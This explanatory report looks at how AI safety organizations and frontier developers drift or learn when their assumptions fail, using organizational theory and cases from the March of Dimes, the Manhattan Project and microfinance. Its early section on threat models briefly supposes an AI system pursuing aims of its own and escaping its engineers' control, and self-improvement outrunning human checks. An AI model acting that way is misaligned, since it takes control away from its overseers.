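# How AI safety organizations change strategy when their assumptions about the danger fail

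## Threat models and why organizations change their goals

AI safety organizations are companies, nonprofits and research groups whose founders expected advanced artificial intelligence (AI) to be dangerous and set out to reduce the danger. Some study how to keep AI systems under human control, others lobby governments, and a few build the most advanced systems themselves, arguing that careful people should be among the builders. Most started with a fairly definite idea of where the danger would come from. Many have since changed their funding, legal form, research plans or public promises, and observers disagree about whether these groups learned something or strayed from their purpose.

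Former employees of OpenAI founded Anthropic in 2021 because they wanted a more careful company at the front of the field. Its charter gives its purpose as "the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI", according to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a chapter that the Harvard Law Review published in 2025. Anthropic is now a frontier developer, meaning a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability. In November 2026, The Next Web reported that the signers of a statement from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety had called it "not a safe AI company". The company may have changed, the world may have changed around it, or the critics may have had a different danger in mind all along. Distinguishing these possibilities requires defining some terms.

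A threat model is an organization's account of what could go wrong, who or what would cause it, and how. In one threat model, a company in a hurry trains a powerful system, its engineers fail to notice that the system pursues aims of its own, and they lose control of it. In another, AI systems build more capable AI systems with little human work, a process called recursive self-improvement, which could move faster than anyone can check the results. A theory of change is the chain of steps by which an organization expects its work to reduce the danger. A company might plan to raise money, train a leading model, use that model to discover how to make such models safe, and publish the method, expecting rivals to copy it or legislators to require it. Two groups can share a threat model and still have opposite theories of change, so that one builds AI and the other campaigns for a ban.

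### Four assumptions that can fail

Plans of this kind lean on at least four assumptions.

- Who the dangerous actor is. Founders may have a particular rival in mind, or a hostile state, or criminals, or the AI system itself. This assumption can fail through the organization's own success. A group of twenty researchers is no danger to anyone, but if it grows into one of the few companies able to build the feared system, its founders' threat model now covers them too.
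- What the work costs. Donors can carry a research group that spends tens of millions of dollars a year. They cannot carry one that needs billions.
- Whether the technical plan works. A research group may bet a decade on one mathematical approach and get nowhere, or find that AI developed along a line to which the approach does not apply.
- Whether governments or competitors will cooperate. A promise to stop at some level of danger makes most sense if a law will bind everyone else to stop there, or if rivals make the same promise and keep it.

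The failures make one another more likely. If the work costs more than donors can give, the organization has to sell something or find a rich partner, and if it sells AI models, it may become a dangerous actor itself.

It is hard to tell whether an organization has changed its goal or only its means. Herbert Simon, who studied decision-making in organizations, pointed out that goals form a hierarchy in which nearly every end is also a means to some further end. Sociologists speak of goal succession when an organization adopts a new goal because it has reached the old one or the old one has become irrelevant, as when the American polio charity now called the March of Dimes turned to other diseases. But someone who thinks the charity's goal was always medical research would say that only the means had changed. For AI safety organizations, it makes sense to define the goal as addressing the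 danger their threat model describes, and to treat money, models, staff, policies and market share as means. Mission drift is movement away from the stated mission that the mission itself does not justify, and most arguments about drift are over whether a given change is justified in this way.

### Goal displacement

The oldest explanation of drift is goal displacement, in which people come to pursue a means, such as growth, revenue or a procedure, as an end. Merton's 1940 essay on bureaucracy, reprinted in *Social Theory and Social Structure* (1957), traced the process in four steps. A bureaucracy needs reliable behavior, so it instills strict devotion to its rules. Officials then treat the rules as absolutes and stop asking what they are for. As a result, they cannot adapt to cases the drafters did not foresee. The features that make the office efficient in general therefore make it inefficient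 in particular cases.

Merton's example was Bernt Balchen, the Norwegian who piloted Admiral Byrd over the South Pole. Balchen declared in 1927 that he intended to become an American citizen, and the law required five years of continuous residence. He went to Antarctica with Byrd's expedition on a ship under the American flag, and worked in a region Americans had explored, occupied and claimed. The naturalization bureau still held that he had left the country, because ruling otherwise would have meant taking a position on an international question.

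Merton thought that officials' desire to protect their jobs explained only part of this, and he gave more weight to sentiment. Organizations demand somewhat more discipline than the work needs, much as an engineer builds a bridge stronger than necessary, and conforming helps officials' careers. Officials also take pride in their craft and resent changes imposed by outsiders. Something similar could happen in an AI laboratory whose staff run the same safety tests before every release. If a new model acquired an ability that none of the tests covered, the staff could follow the safety procedure, record a pass, and release the model without having tested that ability.

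Robert Michels, a sociologist, had described something similar three decades earlier in an organization with far more dramatic aims, the German Social Democratic party, which was committed on paper to revolution. He had been a member until 1907. *Oligarchy*, a selection from his 1911 book *Political Parties*, starts from the fact that ten thousand members cannot meet, let alone deliberate, so they must send delegates. The delegates' work becomes specialized, and the party starts to pay them a salary. Members who once could inspect every account now make do with summary reports. "Who says organization, says oligarchy," Michels concluded. People also came to depend on the party for their living. Of the 141 students at its Berlin training school in 1910–11, Michels counted 52 who were already employed by the labor movement and 49 who got a post in the party or the unions as soon as the course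 ended. The other 40 went back to manual labor, and he observed that people in that position tended to resent the party for it.

Michels found that socialists saw organization as the only means of reaching socialism, so they came to regard the organization as containing the revolution and thought nothing could justify putting it at risk. *Michels, Robert*, an encyclopedia entry on his life and work, classes this as a displacement of goals, from achieving a socialist society to perpetuating the party. The entry also stresses that Michels did not need bad motives to explain it. The leaders he described believed in democracy but departed from it because of what running a large party required. A safety-minded AI company can similarly reason that it can only help if it is at the frontier, so whatever keeps it there helps. This reasoning is hard to dismiss because it might be correct.

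Michels's conclusion is weaker than his name for it, the iron law of oligarchy, suggests. The encyclopedia entry lists ten different things that he called oligarchy, from the existence of leaders to the co-opting of opponents, and critics such as Robert Dahl tried to show that some can occur without the others. Michels also drew much of his evidence from working-class organizations, whose leaders could hardly return to the factory floor after years in an office. Leading AI researchers are in nearly the opposite position because many other employers would hire them. Fear of losing one's livelihood therefore explains less about an AI company than about the Social Democrats, unless the researchers hold their wealth in the company's shares.

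A nonprofit's goals can be displaced without anyone becoming attached to bureaucratic rules. Tremblay Boire (2014) distinguished two kinds of mission drift. In administrative drift, fundraising and management crowd out the programs they were supposed to support. In programmatic drift, a nonprofit takes on programs that do not fit its mission because it needs the money to survive. An AI safety nonprofit has begun to drift programmatically when it accepts a grant for work it considers marginal and then hires people to do that work.

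### Resource dependence

Goal displacement arises inside an organization, whereas Jeffrey Pfeffer and Gerald Salancik, in *The External Control of Organizations* (1978), looked for the causes of organizational behavior outside it. Resource dependence is the power that a supplier of money, computing power, staff or access gains over an organization that cannot easily replace it.

The importance of the resource depends on how large a share of the organization's inputs it makes up and whether the organization could carry on without it. Electricity is a small item in most office budgets, but few offices can work without it. Control over the resource is the ability to decide who gets it and on what terms, which may come from ownership, law, or simply holding the right position. Alternatives also matter, because a customer with ten possible suppliers can ignore the wishes of any one of them.

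Suppose two laboratories each spend $1 billion a year on computing power. The first buys 10% of it from one supplier and the rest from several others, while the second buys 80% from that same supplier. The supplier wants both laboratories to cut safety testing before each release from eight weeks to two, because it earns more when new models reach customers sooner. A laboratory that lost a supplier would need nine months to find new capacity and would pay 50% more for it.

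If the 10% laboratory refuses and the supplier withdraws, it runs on 90% of its computing power for nine months and then pays $150 million a year for what used to cost $100 million. That hurts, but managers who believe the eight weeks are necessary can bear the loss. The 80% laboratory would run on a fifth of its computing power for nine months and then pay $1.2 billion a year for what used to cost $800 million. It would probably release no new model in those nine months and lose many customers. Its managers may care about safety just as much, but they have a much stronger reason to persuade themselves that two weeks is enough.

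The percentages can mislead, though. If the 10% laboratory can train its large models only on that supplier's chips, and uses everything else to serve customers, it is nearly as exposed as the 80% laboratory. If five other suppliers would immediately sell to the 80% laboratory at the same price, its supplier has little power over it. Dependence can also run both ways, and power comes from the difference between the two dependences. A supplier that gets half its revenue from one laboratory, or owns a large block of its shares, will hesitate to cut it off.

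Pfeffer and Salancik listed ten conditions under which an organization will give in to an outside demand. Two of them matter a good deal for safety. The party making the demand must be able to see whether the organization complies, and the demand must not conflict with what other indispensable parties want. If the supplier demands a two-week test and the laboratory's best engineers would resign over it, the managers can't satisfy both, and they may refuse the supplier. When the engineers and the supplier both want something that reduces safety, the same condition makes the laboratory more likely to give in.

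The evidence that dependence changes organizations is strongest for their structure. A 2013 meta-analysis by Johannes Drees and Pursey Heugens found that dependence makes organizations more likely to merge and to form alliances, joint ventures and links between boards, and that these arrangements increase their autonomy. It is therefore fairly well established that dependent organizations change their structure, but whether they also change their goals has to be argued case by case.

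### Hybrid organizations

An organization can stop depending on donors by earning its own income, though it then depends on customers and usually on investors. A hybrid organization pursues a social mission and commercial income at the same time. *The governance of social enterprises* (Ebrahim, Battilana and Mair, 2014) distinguishes two ideal types. In a differentiated hybrid, sales pay for the mission, as when a museum shop sells postcards and the profit goes to the exhibitions. In an integrated hybrid, the sales themselves serve the mission.

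TriplePundit's summary of the work defines the integrated type a little too narrowly, as organizations whose customers and beneficiaries are the same people, such as many microfinance lenders. *Purpose, Commitment and Coordination Around Small Wins* (Wolf and Mair, 2019) counts as integrated any organization that pursues its social and commercial goals through a single activity. One of its examples is Auticon, which employs people on the autism spectrum in information technology. Auticon's customers are the businesses that buy the work, and its beneficiaries are its employees. The bakery Hot Bread Kitchen is also integrated in this wider sense. According to the Stanford Social Innovation Review, its founder planned for a single strategy to produce both revenue and social benefit, with bread sales reducing the bakery's need for donations.

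Integrated hybrids have the advantage that doing more business means doing more good. Wolf and Mair thought this integration also made them harder to keep on course, because there is no separate mission department to defend. They described Quinoa, a private school in Berlin where fees from better-off families pay for children whose parents cannot afford any. By admitting slightly more paying pupils each year, the school could end up with many more children from comfortable homes than it intended, without anyone abandoning the mission. Wolf and Mair gave this as a risk and did not report that it had happened. They also noted that investors and funders who dislike the direction can leave, while beneficiaries often have nowhere else to go and little say over decisions.

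Whether a safety-minded frontier developer is a differentiated or an integrated hybrid depends on its leaders' theory of change. If they see revenue as a way to pay for safety research, the company is a differentiated hybrid, and a sufficiently rich donor could replace the customers. If they think a careful company needs a large market share to set the standard for others, it is an integrated hybrid, and no donation could replace them. One test is whether the company would stop selling if someone gave it the same amount of money. Either type differs from a bakery or a school because its work is meant to benefit everyone, including the majority who buy nothing from it, and because its product is what may be dangerous under the threat model.

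### Amoral drift

Once a hybrid sells shares, investors can also affect its goals. The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales use the term "amoral drift" for market pressure that leads companies to drop social commitments over time. Their argument holds even if most shareholders are decent people.

Hart and Zingales (2017), in *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value*, imagined a company that can operate clean, with $100 of profit and no damage to outsiders, or dirty, with $150 of profit and $60 of damage. Clean is better for society, with a net benefit of $100 rather than $90. Each shareholder gives the damage a weight λ, between 0 and 1, when she feels responsible for it. She votes for clean if 100 > 150 − 60λ, that is, if λ > 5/6. Suppose most shareholders have a λ above 5/6 and the board keeps the company clean, so the market values it at $100. The drift then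 happens as follows, with illustrative bid prices.

1. A bidder who cares only about money makes an unconditional offer at a price that values the company at $120. He announces that if he gets a majority he will force out everyone else at $110.
2. Each shareholder owns so little that her decision will almost certainly not settle the outcome. She barely feels responsible, and the damage drops out of her calculation.
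3. If she expects the bid to fail, she should sell at $120 and buy back at $100. If she expects it to succeed, $120 is better than $110. So she sells whatever she expects, and so does everyone else.
4. The bidder makes the company dirty and keeps the $30 between what he paid and what it now earns.
5. Boards can work this out in advance, and those that want to stay in charge go dirty before a bidder arrives.

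The model has no equivalent pressure turning dirty companies clean. A public-spirited buyer would have to pay $150 for a dirty company that will earn $100 once she has cleaned it up, so she would lose $50. This assumes that people get no lasting satisfaction from doing the right thing. Hart and Zingales conceded that this assumption can be questioned, and the asymmetry would no longer hold if a billionaire did enjoy owning a clean company.

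They also conceded that the takeover route is mostly closed in the United States. Delaware courts have made it very hard for bidders to offer latecomers a much worse price, and the defenses known as poison pills in effect force a bidder to win a shareholder vote first, which gives decent shareholders a say. The remaining drift comes from directors and fund managers who believe the law obliges them to maximize share value. Hart and Zingales thought this belief was mistaken, but it can still influence a board's decisions.

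The takeover explanation fits even less well for AI companies that have not yet sold shares to the public. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* also predicts that these companies will move toward profit, but for a different reason. It argues that OpenAI and Anthropic both weakened their shareholders' power while giving employees and big technology suppliers a stake in future profits. It predicts that these "superstakeholders" will push the companies toward profit just as shareholders would have. This argument adds equity to resource dependence, since the people whom the company cannot replace also gain when it puts income first.

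In Hart and Zingales's model, fierce competition makes good behavior cheaper for shareholders, though people often assume the opposite. Suppose a company can make 100 units, at $6 each if production is dirty or $8 if it is clean, and dirty production does $300 of damage regardless of quantity. At a market price of $10, the dirty method earns $400 and the clean one $200, so clean production costs shareholders $200 and anyone whose λ is above 2/3 votes for it. If competition pushes the price down to $7, clean production would lose money, so the clean option is to close and earn nothing. The dirty method would earn $100, so closing costs shareholders only $100, and a λ above 1/3 is enough. But good behavior now means shutting down, and Hart and Zingales pointed out that managers and workers may put the company's survival first, as in Michels's party, and persuade the shareholders to do the same.

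With only two competitors, a clean company that gives up the market leaves all of it to its dirty rival, which may do more damage than the clean company would have done. Hart and Zingales asked whether it is acceptable to do something bad because others would do it anyway, and left the question open. Safety-minded frontier developers have in effect answered yes. How good that answer is depends heavily on how much worse the rival is. That judgment is part of a company's threat model, and the company has a strong incentive to get it wrong.

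### Decoupling

An organization under pressure can also keep its stated goals but stop acting on them. Sociologists call the gap between formal policy and actual practice decoupling. John Meyer and Brian Rowan, who made the idea prominent in 1977, argued that organizations adopt many formal structures because outsiders expect them, then keep those structures from affecting daily work. Michels had already documented a case in the German Social Democratic party. According to *Michels, Robert*, he compared the party's radical declarations on war and the general strike with its cautious policy and showed how far apart they were.

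Wolf and Mair found that legal forms can be used in the same way. Some European social enterprises that operate as for-profit companies add a nonprofit arm to signal their commitment, but the arm does little to hold them to it. A public benefit corporation (PBC), such as Anthropic, is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public benefit. The form permits directors to put the mission first, but courts rarely second-guess how they strike the balance, so a PBC with devoted directors can have the same charter as one with indifferent directors. Safety policies raise the same difficulty. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), its published policy on catastrophic risk, first issued in September 2023, sets out the company's commitments, but someone has to check separately what its engineers do on the day before a release.

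Decoupling is close to the reverse of the problem Merton described, in which officials follow a rule but forget its purpose. A decoupled organization displays the rule but ignores it in practice. The paperwork may look the same in both cases, but stricter enforcement would help with decoupling and make Merton's problem worse.

### When changing the plan is learning

*Organizational Learning* (1978), by Chris Argyris and Donald Schön, gives reasons to see some change as healthy, whereas the discussion so far has treated it mainly as a symptom of problems. The book distinguishes two ways of responding to error. In single-loop learning, people correct what they do without questioning their aims and assumptions, much as a thermostat turns on the heat when a room gets cold. In double-loop learning, they also question those aims and assumptions, which is like asking whether the thermostat is set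 to the right temperature. A safety organization that speeds up its tests because they are too slow is doing single-loop learning. If it concludes that its tests cannot detect the danger at all and rethinks its purpose, it is doing double-loop learning.

On this view, an organization that never revises its theory of change is more worrying than one that does. Merton would have agreed. He borrowed Thorstein Veblen's idea of trained incapacity, in which a skill that worked under old conditions becomes a blind spot under new ones. His example was chickens that have learned to come for food when a bell rings, and still come when the farmer rings it to slaughter them. A research group that keeps at a failed program out of loyalty has turned a means into an end just as much as a company that chases revenue, but it is less likely to be accused of this because nobody gets rich from it.

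But Argyris and Schön gave reasons to doubt an organization's claim that it has learned. They distinguished the theory people profess from the one that can be inferred from their actions, and reported that most people, when an error threatens to embarrass them, protect themselves and avoid testing their assumptions in public. Real double-loop learning was rare in the organizations they studied, although organizations often announce it.

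Drift and learning are hard to tell apart because they often lead to the same announcement. For example, a company might promise to hold back a dangerous model because it expects its rivals to do the same, then drop the promise when they do not. It may have recognized that unilateral restraint no longer reduces the danger, or it may equally be using that argument to justify what its investors wanted. People involved in the same decision may also have different motives.

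### Four questions for telling drift from learning

The four questions below are original to this report. No single one is enough to decide a case, and an organization that knew the questions could prepare answers that look good.

*Was the assumption stated beforehand?* If founders wrote down that they expected donors to cover their costs, and the costs then rose a hundredfold, anyone can check that the assumption failed. But if an organization first mentions an assumption when announcing that it has abandoned it, it may have invented the assumption to justify the change. Founders cannot write down everything they take for granted, so the lack of an earlier statement is only weak evidence against them. A statement vague enough to fit any outcome should count about the same as no statement.

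Evidence against a threat model is stronger when the organization could not have arranged it to suit its own interests. Examples include the price of chips, the defeat of a bill in a legislature and a rival's release date. An organization's own judgment that its latest model is safe enough to sell is weaker evidence, even when sincere. Most real cases involve both, because the event is external but the organization decides what it implies.

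Whether an organization's revisions ever reduce its income or power helps distinguish learning from drift. A series of revisions is better evidence than a single one. If honest learning were equally likely to favor more income or less, five revisions in a row would all favor more income about once in 32 times. That figure overstates the case, since real revisions are not independent and a single failed assumption about costs can push several decisions the same way. It still seems right to grow more suspicious as the run gets longer. A revision that gives up real revenue is strong evidence of learning, because the pressures behind drift seldom produce one.

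To judge whether an organization changed its goals because it learned something, an outsider can ask who could have refused the change. It should be a person or body with the legal power to refuse, enough information to know when to, and little to gain from agreeing. At Anthropic the obvious candidate is the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), which elects directors to the company's board and has no financial stake in it. The power to refuse has to be decisive, because Hart and Zingales show that shareholders who would vote to keep a company clean will still sell to a bidder who plans to run it dirty when their own choice doesn't affect the outcome. Pfeffer and Salancik's conditions suggest also checking whether the power is usable, since even a board with an absolute legal veto may be unable to use it if the staff or the main supplier would leave in response. Written consent from people who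 could have refused and withstood the consequences is about the best evidence of learning that an outsider can hope to find, while consent from people whose savings depended on the change is much weaker evidence.

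## Before AI: organizations that lost their enemy or their purpose

Drift is easier to tell from learning when the outcome is known, and most AI safety organizations are too young to have a known outcome. Older organizations have faced similar situations. A polio charity funded the vaccine that made the charity unnecessary. Physicists joined the Manhattan Project, the American program to build an atomic bomb, because they feared that Germany would build one, and then learned that it was not close to doing so. Lenders that wanted to help the poor took money from investors who wanted a return.

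### The polio charity after the vaccine

President Franklin Roosevelt founded the National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis in 1938 and put his former law partner, Basil O'Connor, in charge. The foundation relied on small gifts from tens of millions of people, which volunteers in its county chapters collected in an annual campaign called the March of Dimes. It paid for research, training and polio patients' care. According to Time's *Medicine* column in the summer of 1958, it had raised $560 million in 20 years and spent $34 million, about 6% of that, on the research that produced the Salk vaccine and other advances.

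The March of Dimes started planning its change of course before donations shrank, as Baghdady and Maddock showed in *Marching to a Different Mission* (2008). *The March of Dimes Foundation*, a history from Arizona State University, presents the change as a result of the drop in donations after the vaccine. O'Connor saw the problem in 1951, when Jonas Salk, whose work the foundation was funding, began to develop a vaccine. He told Melvin Glasser, a friend from the Red Cross, that he felt like the head of General Motors waiting for his automobile to become obsolete, and asked Glasser to be "in charge of worrying" about the future. So the foundation's leaders can't have invented the failed assumption afterwards to excuse a change they already wanted.

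Glasser was unusually methodical. In early 1954 the Gallup organization surveyed 2,000 members of the public, along with volunteers around the country, and a Columbia University bureau interviewed another 1,000 people and 234 chapter leaders. The answers suggested that the foundation could probably expand into other health programs if it kept its middle-class volunteers and local chapters. O'Connor decided that closing the foundation would be "a criminal disservice to the American people," much the same view that Michels's socialists had taken of their party.

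Glasser then wrote 28 criteria for a new mission and identified 16 health problems that needed urgent attention. One essential criterion was that the problem should threaten people in every region and class, because the organization relied on small donations.

Criteria like this one mattered a great deal when the foundation considered mental health. On the day of the vaccine announcement in April 1955, O'Connor called it the greatest single problem facing the country and said the foundation was thinking of taking it on, according to an oral history from Columbia University Libraries (2006). He and three advisers made the decision in the Bahamas in November 1956. According to Baghdady and Maddock, the group worried that the stigma of mental illness would deter donors, that little of the foundation's research would apply, and that volunteers would have nothing useful to do. They chose arthritis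 and birth defects instead, which crippled children as polio did and called for similar rehabilitation. One adviser also thought a virus might cause arthritis, which would give the foundation's virus researchers something to work on.

These were sensible reasons, since an organization should do what it is good at. But O'Connor and his advisers were looking for a problem to fit their volunteers, donors and laboratories, and they passed over the one he had called the most important.

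In July 1958 O'Connor shortened the name to the National Foundation and announced that it would be a "flexible force" against new health problems as they arose. The change did not revive public contributions, which had peaked at more than $64 million in 1954, fell for ten years, and did not return to that level until the 1980s. By 1959 the chapters in half the states were insolvent and owed hospitals about $7 million. *Toward Greater Victories*, a newspaper item from the time of the change, included a promise to help polio patients for as long as they needed care. O'Connor ended that help in 1960, and more volunteers left than he had expected.

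The foundation recovered after it narrowed its aims. In 1964 O'Connor gave up the arthritis program to a strengthened rival, the Arthritis Foundation, and kept birth defects. In the next year's campaign, contributions rose for the first time in a decade. In its own history, March of Dimes says that O'Connor announced birth defects prevention as its mission in 1958, which makes the change look much more direct than it was.

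The sociologist David Sills had studied the volunteers as the vaccine was ending the epidemics. In 1957 he predicted that the foundation would adapt, because the volunteers had already turned it into something broader than a single-purpose association. *Voluntary Associations*, his later encyclopedia entry, cites the same study as evidence that most people join an association because someone asks them to. People recruited this way could be loyal to their chapter and its campaign without caring much which disease came next.

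The foundation's structure also made closure less likely. Sills distinguished national organizations with authority at headquarters from federations of semi-independent units. O'Connor's foundation was centralized, so he could commit it to new diseases. The officials of the arthritis charity had agreed to merge with his foundation in the 1950s, but their chapters voted the merger down.

Sills judged in his entry that events had proved him right, because in 1967 the foundation was still a successful health charity. But he was assessing his own forecast, and donations had fallen for most of the intervening decade. Baghdady and Maddock found that many chapters still thought of themselves as part of "the Polio Foundation." Sills seems to have been right that the organization would survive, but too optimistic about how easily its supporters would move from polio to other diseases.

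Other associations did worse. The Townsend Organization campaigned during the Depression for government pensions for the elderly. When the Depression ended, it could no longer recruit, and it turned to offering recreation to old people and supporting itself with retail sales. A few groups have disbanded, including the Sons of Liberty, who organized resistance to British rule in the American colonies and dissolved once the Revolution had achieved their purpose. Sills warned that such case studies were too fragmentary to show when an organization will adapt.

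### The bomb scientists after Germany's failure

Many of the Manhattan Project's scientists believed that Hitler would get an atomic bomb and that only an Allied bomb could deter him from using it. In August 1939 the physicists Leo Szilard and Albert Einstein urged Roosevelt to support atomic research because Germany had already begun. According to *Nuclear archaeology reassesses Heisenberg's last reactor experiment*, the Americans mainly saw themselves as catching up until 1942. That year Germany suffered military setbacks and lowered the priority of its nuclear research, so the American program was only starting to grow when its main assumption failed.

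The scientists building the American bomb were slow to learn that Germany would not get one. According to the Federation of American Scientists (1994), British scientists knew this by the summer of 1943 but made no great effort to alert their American colleagues, who did not accept what they did hear. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, sent an intelligence mission called Alsos into Europe behind the advancing armies. In Strasbourg in late 1944, it found German physicists' papers that showed how little the Germans had achieved. In a comment on Wellerstein's *The "Doubts" of General Groves (1946)* (2012), Stan Norris, a biographer of Groves, wrote that Groves himself became certain at the end of November or the beginning of December. Norris added that Groves tried to limit who knew, so that the scientists would keep working.

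Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist in the British delegation at Los Alamos, sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve 1944. He explained why in a 1985 article, which the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History excerpts as *Rotblat Account*. In March 1944, he wrote, Groves remarked at dinner that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets, then allies. Late that year, it became evident that the Germans had abandoned their bomb project, and Rotblat no longer had a reason to be there.

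Rotblat also collected the reasons other scientists gave for staying. The most common was curiosity about whether the calculations would prove right. Some thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan quickly, and wanted to put off any debate until peace came. Others agreed that the project should have stopped but feared for their careers. He thought these scientists were a minority, and that most were content to let others decide how their work was used.

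Norris pointed out that Rotblat stayed for about eight months after the dinner, so Groves's remark can hardly have been what made him leave. Rotblat's later interviews are consistent with that. In 1998 he said he had realized soon after arriving, from the size of the American effort, that Germany was unlikely to build a bomb, but had stayed in case the Germans found a shortcut. In the 1990s he also recalled that James Chadwick, who led the British delegation, had told him of an intelligence report on the German program, and that he asked to leave a few days later. That timing fits the date when Groves became certain about the program.

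His motives are harder to check. According to Wellerstein, Rotblat's biographer, Andrew Brown, argued that the British had in effect pushed Rotblat out. Groves was quarreling with them over French scientists who wanted to go home to a Communist colleague. Chadwick could simplify matters by removing everyone who was not British, and Rotblat had refused to give up his Polish nationality. Rotblat warned in 1985 that he was leaving out personal matters that might be important. *Joseph Rotblat, the Bomb and Anomalies from His Archive* (2013) reports that his papers contradict parts of his account.

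The documents may not settle why Rotblat left. He wrote that he and Chadwick had agreed on a cover story, that he was worried about his wife in Poland, so we would expect a file to give a personal reason whether or not he left on principle. He also lost a box of his notes and letters on the train to New York. The timing of his departure is well supported, but the claim that he left only for reasons of conscience rests mostly on his own word, published 40 years later.

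Papers from 1945 are better evidence of what other scientists thought. On June 11, a month after Germany surrendered, a committee of Chicago scientists under James Franck sent the government a report arguing against a surprise attack on Japan. They wanted the United States to demonstrate the bomb to representatives of the United Nations first, in a desert or on a barren island. They argued mainly that no country could keep a monopoly on the bomb for long, and that a surprise attack would destroy the trust needed for international control. Five days later, a panel of four leading physicists, including Robert Oppenheimer, advised that no demonstration was likely to end the war.

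Szilard, who had helped start the program, wrote a petition to President Truman dated July 17, the day after the first test. He and 69 other signers said they had feared an atomic attack on the United States, but Germany's defeat had removed this danger. They asked Truman not to use the bomb unless he had published detailed surrender terms and Japan, knowing them, had refused to surrender. Even then, they asked him to consider his moral responsibilities before deciding. The petition did not reach him before the bombing of Hiroshima.

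These scientists therefore knew, and wrote down, that the original assumption had failed, but neither group asked for the work to stop. By then they could hope to influence only how the government used the bomb. If Rotblat remembered the dinner correctly, Groves had no reason to stop either, because his threat model had never depended on Germany.

### Lenders to the poor after the investors came

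Microfinance provides small loans and other financial services to people whom ordinary banks ignore. Many early lenders were nonprofits that depended on donations. From the 1990s, some became commercial companies because donations could not fund as much lending as they wanted to do. Of these older cases, microfinance is the closest to a safety organization that finds its work costs more than donations can cover.

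Julie Battilana and Silvia Dorado's *Building Sustainable Hybrid Organizations* (2010) compares two of the first commercial microfinance lenders, Banco Solidario and Caja Los Andes in Bolivia. Microfinance loan officer was a new job, so both lenders had to decide what kind of person to hire. Banco Solidario hired experienced people from social work and banking and tried to unite them around its mission. According to the Stanford Social Innovation Review, radical social workers had never expected to work in a bank, and bankers had never expected to hold meetings in a crowded market. The former social workers stressed getting loans to poor entrepreneurs, while the former bankers stressed repayment and interest, and the disagreement became personal.

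Los Andes hired university graduates with almost no work experience and trained them itself. *Cracking the organizational challenge of pursuing joint social and financial goals* (Battilana, 2018) adds that the same employees and units handled both the social and the commercial side, and that the company rewarded them for the combined work. Los Andes kept pursuing both goals. Its training stressed doing the job well, whereas Banco Solidario's stressed the mission. This is somewhat at odds with Merton, who thought goal displacement begins with pride in good procedure. Staff trained this way may quarrel less but may be slower to notice when the procedure no longer helps the borrowers.

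Battilana and Dorado thought there was a limit to how much hiring and training could reduce the tension. Two banks in one country are also little evidence on which to base advice. Approaches other than hiring beginners have worked too. Battilana described a study of French companies that employ the long-term unemployed, using data from 2003 to 2007. These companies kept social workers and production supervisors in separate roles, and the ones that did well on both goals held regular meetings where the two groups argued over trade-offs until they agreed.

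The best-known accusation of mission drift concerns Compartamos, a Mexican lender that began as a nonprofit in 1990 and later became a bank. In April 2007 its owners sold about 30% of its shares to the public for roughly $450 million, none of which went to the bank. Borrowers were paying close to 100% a year in interest, including tax. Muhammad Yunus, who founded the Grameen Bank in Bangladesh, said that Compartamos had become the kind of moneylender that microcredit was supposed to replace.

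Its defenders replied that profits had let the bank grow from about 60,000 borrowers in 2000 to more than 600,000 at the end of 2006, growth that donors would not have funded. They also pointed out that nonprofit and public bodies owned about two-thirds of the shares before the sale, so most of the gain went to organizations with a social purpose. But those organizations had approved the interest rates as shareholders, so their social purpose had not protected borrowers from high prices.

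Compartamos might be an exception. In *Microfinance Mission Drift?* (2010), Roy Mersland and Reidar Øystein Strøm tested whether mission drift was common, using data on 379 lenders in 74 countries over 11 years. Their main measure was average loan size, because poorer people usually borrow less. They also checked whether lenders were shifting toward urban customers, toward men, or from group loans to individual ones. Average loan size had not grown across the industry, and they found no general shift toward individual or urban lending. Lenders that earned more profit per customer tended to make larger loans, but so did lenders with higher costs. Mersland and Strøm concluded that a lender could largely avoid drift by becoming more efficient.

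In 2007, Robert Cull, Asli Demirgüç-Kunt and Jonathan Morduch found more mixed results among 124 lenders in 49 countries. Among lenders to individuals, those that were financially self-sufficient made smaller loans and reached more women, the opposite of what a simple theory of drift predicts. But larger lenders made bigger loans and reached fewer women. Battilana also cited a study of lenders in more than 100 countries, in which the trade-off between social and financial goals depended on the local culture.

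Average loan size is an imperfect measure of whether a lender has stayed faithful to its mission. If a lender with 1,000 borrowers, each with a $200 loan, adds 100 shopkeepers with loans of $2,000, the average rises from $200 to about $364. Yet the lender still serves all its poor customers and may be using the shopkeepers' interest to subsidize them. Yunus was angry about the price of Compartamos's loans, which average loan size doesn't capture. Compartamos made small loans, mostly to women, and would have looked faithful to its mission by this measure.

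### What the cases predict for a safety organization

If a safety organization's assumptions fail, its leaders will probably keep the organization and look for a new use for it. O'Connor did this openly and used surveys. A company with a large computing cluster and hundreds of engineers has a similar reason to prefer a theory of change that needs both. It would be a bad sign if its leaders named one problem as the most important and then chose to work on another that suited their staff and investors better. The prediction that leaders will keep the organization probably understates how often organizations close, because researchers pay more attention to the ones that survive.

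Employees who joined because of one particular danger will mostly stay when it recedes or when they learn that their leaders had a different danger in mind. They are likely to object late, and to object to how the organization uses what they have built. The Chicago scientists wrote their report and petition more than six months after Groves knew that Germany had no atomic bomb. A right to object is less useful when managers control the evidence that would give employees a reason to object.

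The microfinance studies are more encouraging. The average lender took on commercial pressures without abandoning the poor, which is a reason to doubt that investors' money inevitably pulls an organization away from its mission. But an industry average offers little reassurance when only a few companies can build the most dangerous systems, because one company that drifted as Compartamos did would matter far more than Compartamos did among hundreds of lenders. The studies also suggest that a safety organization can look faithful to its mission on whichever measure is easiest to collect. For example, it might publish more safety papers each year while releasing models faster than anyone can test them.

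The biggest difference is that a failed assumption is harder to recognize in AI safety. A field trial with 1.8 million schoolchildren showed that the polio vaccine worked, and the public could then watch cases fall. Nobody can count the AI catastrophes that a safety organization has prevented. Most of these organizations also think the danger has grown, which gives them a better reason to continue than O'Connor had, but also an excuse that is harder to check.

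Only the Manhattan Project built the thing its members feared, but it is a poor match in other ways. Its scientists worked under wartime military secrecy, and Rotblat could not tell his colleagues why he was leaving. An AI researcher who loses faith in an employer can usually resign and explain why publicly. But unlike AI companies, the Manhattan Project had no investors and did not need to sell what it built to fund further work.

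## 2010 to 2019: DeepMind and OpenAI seek money and computing power

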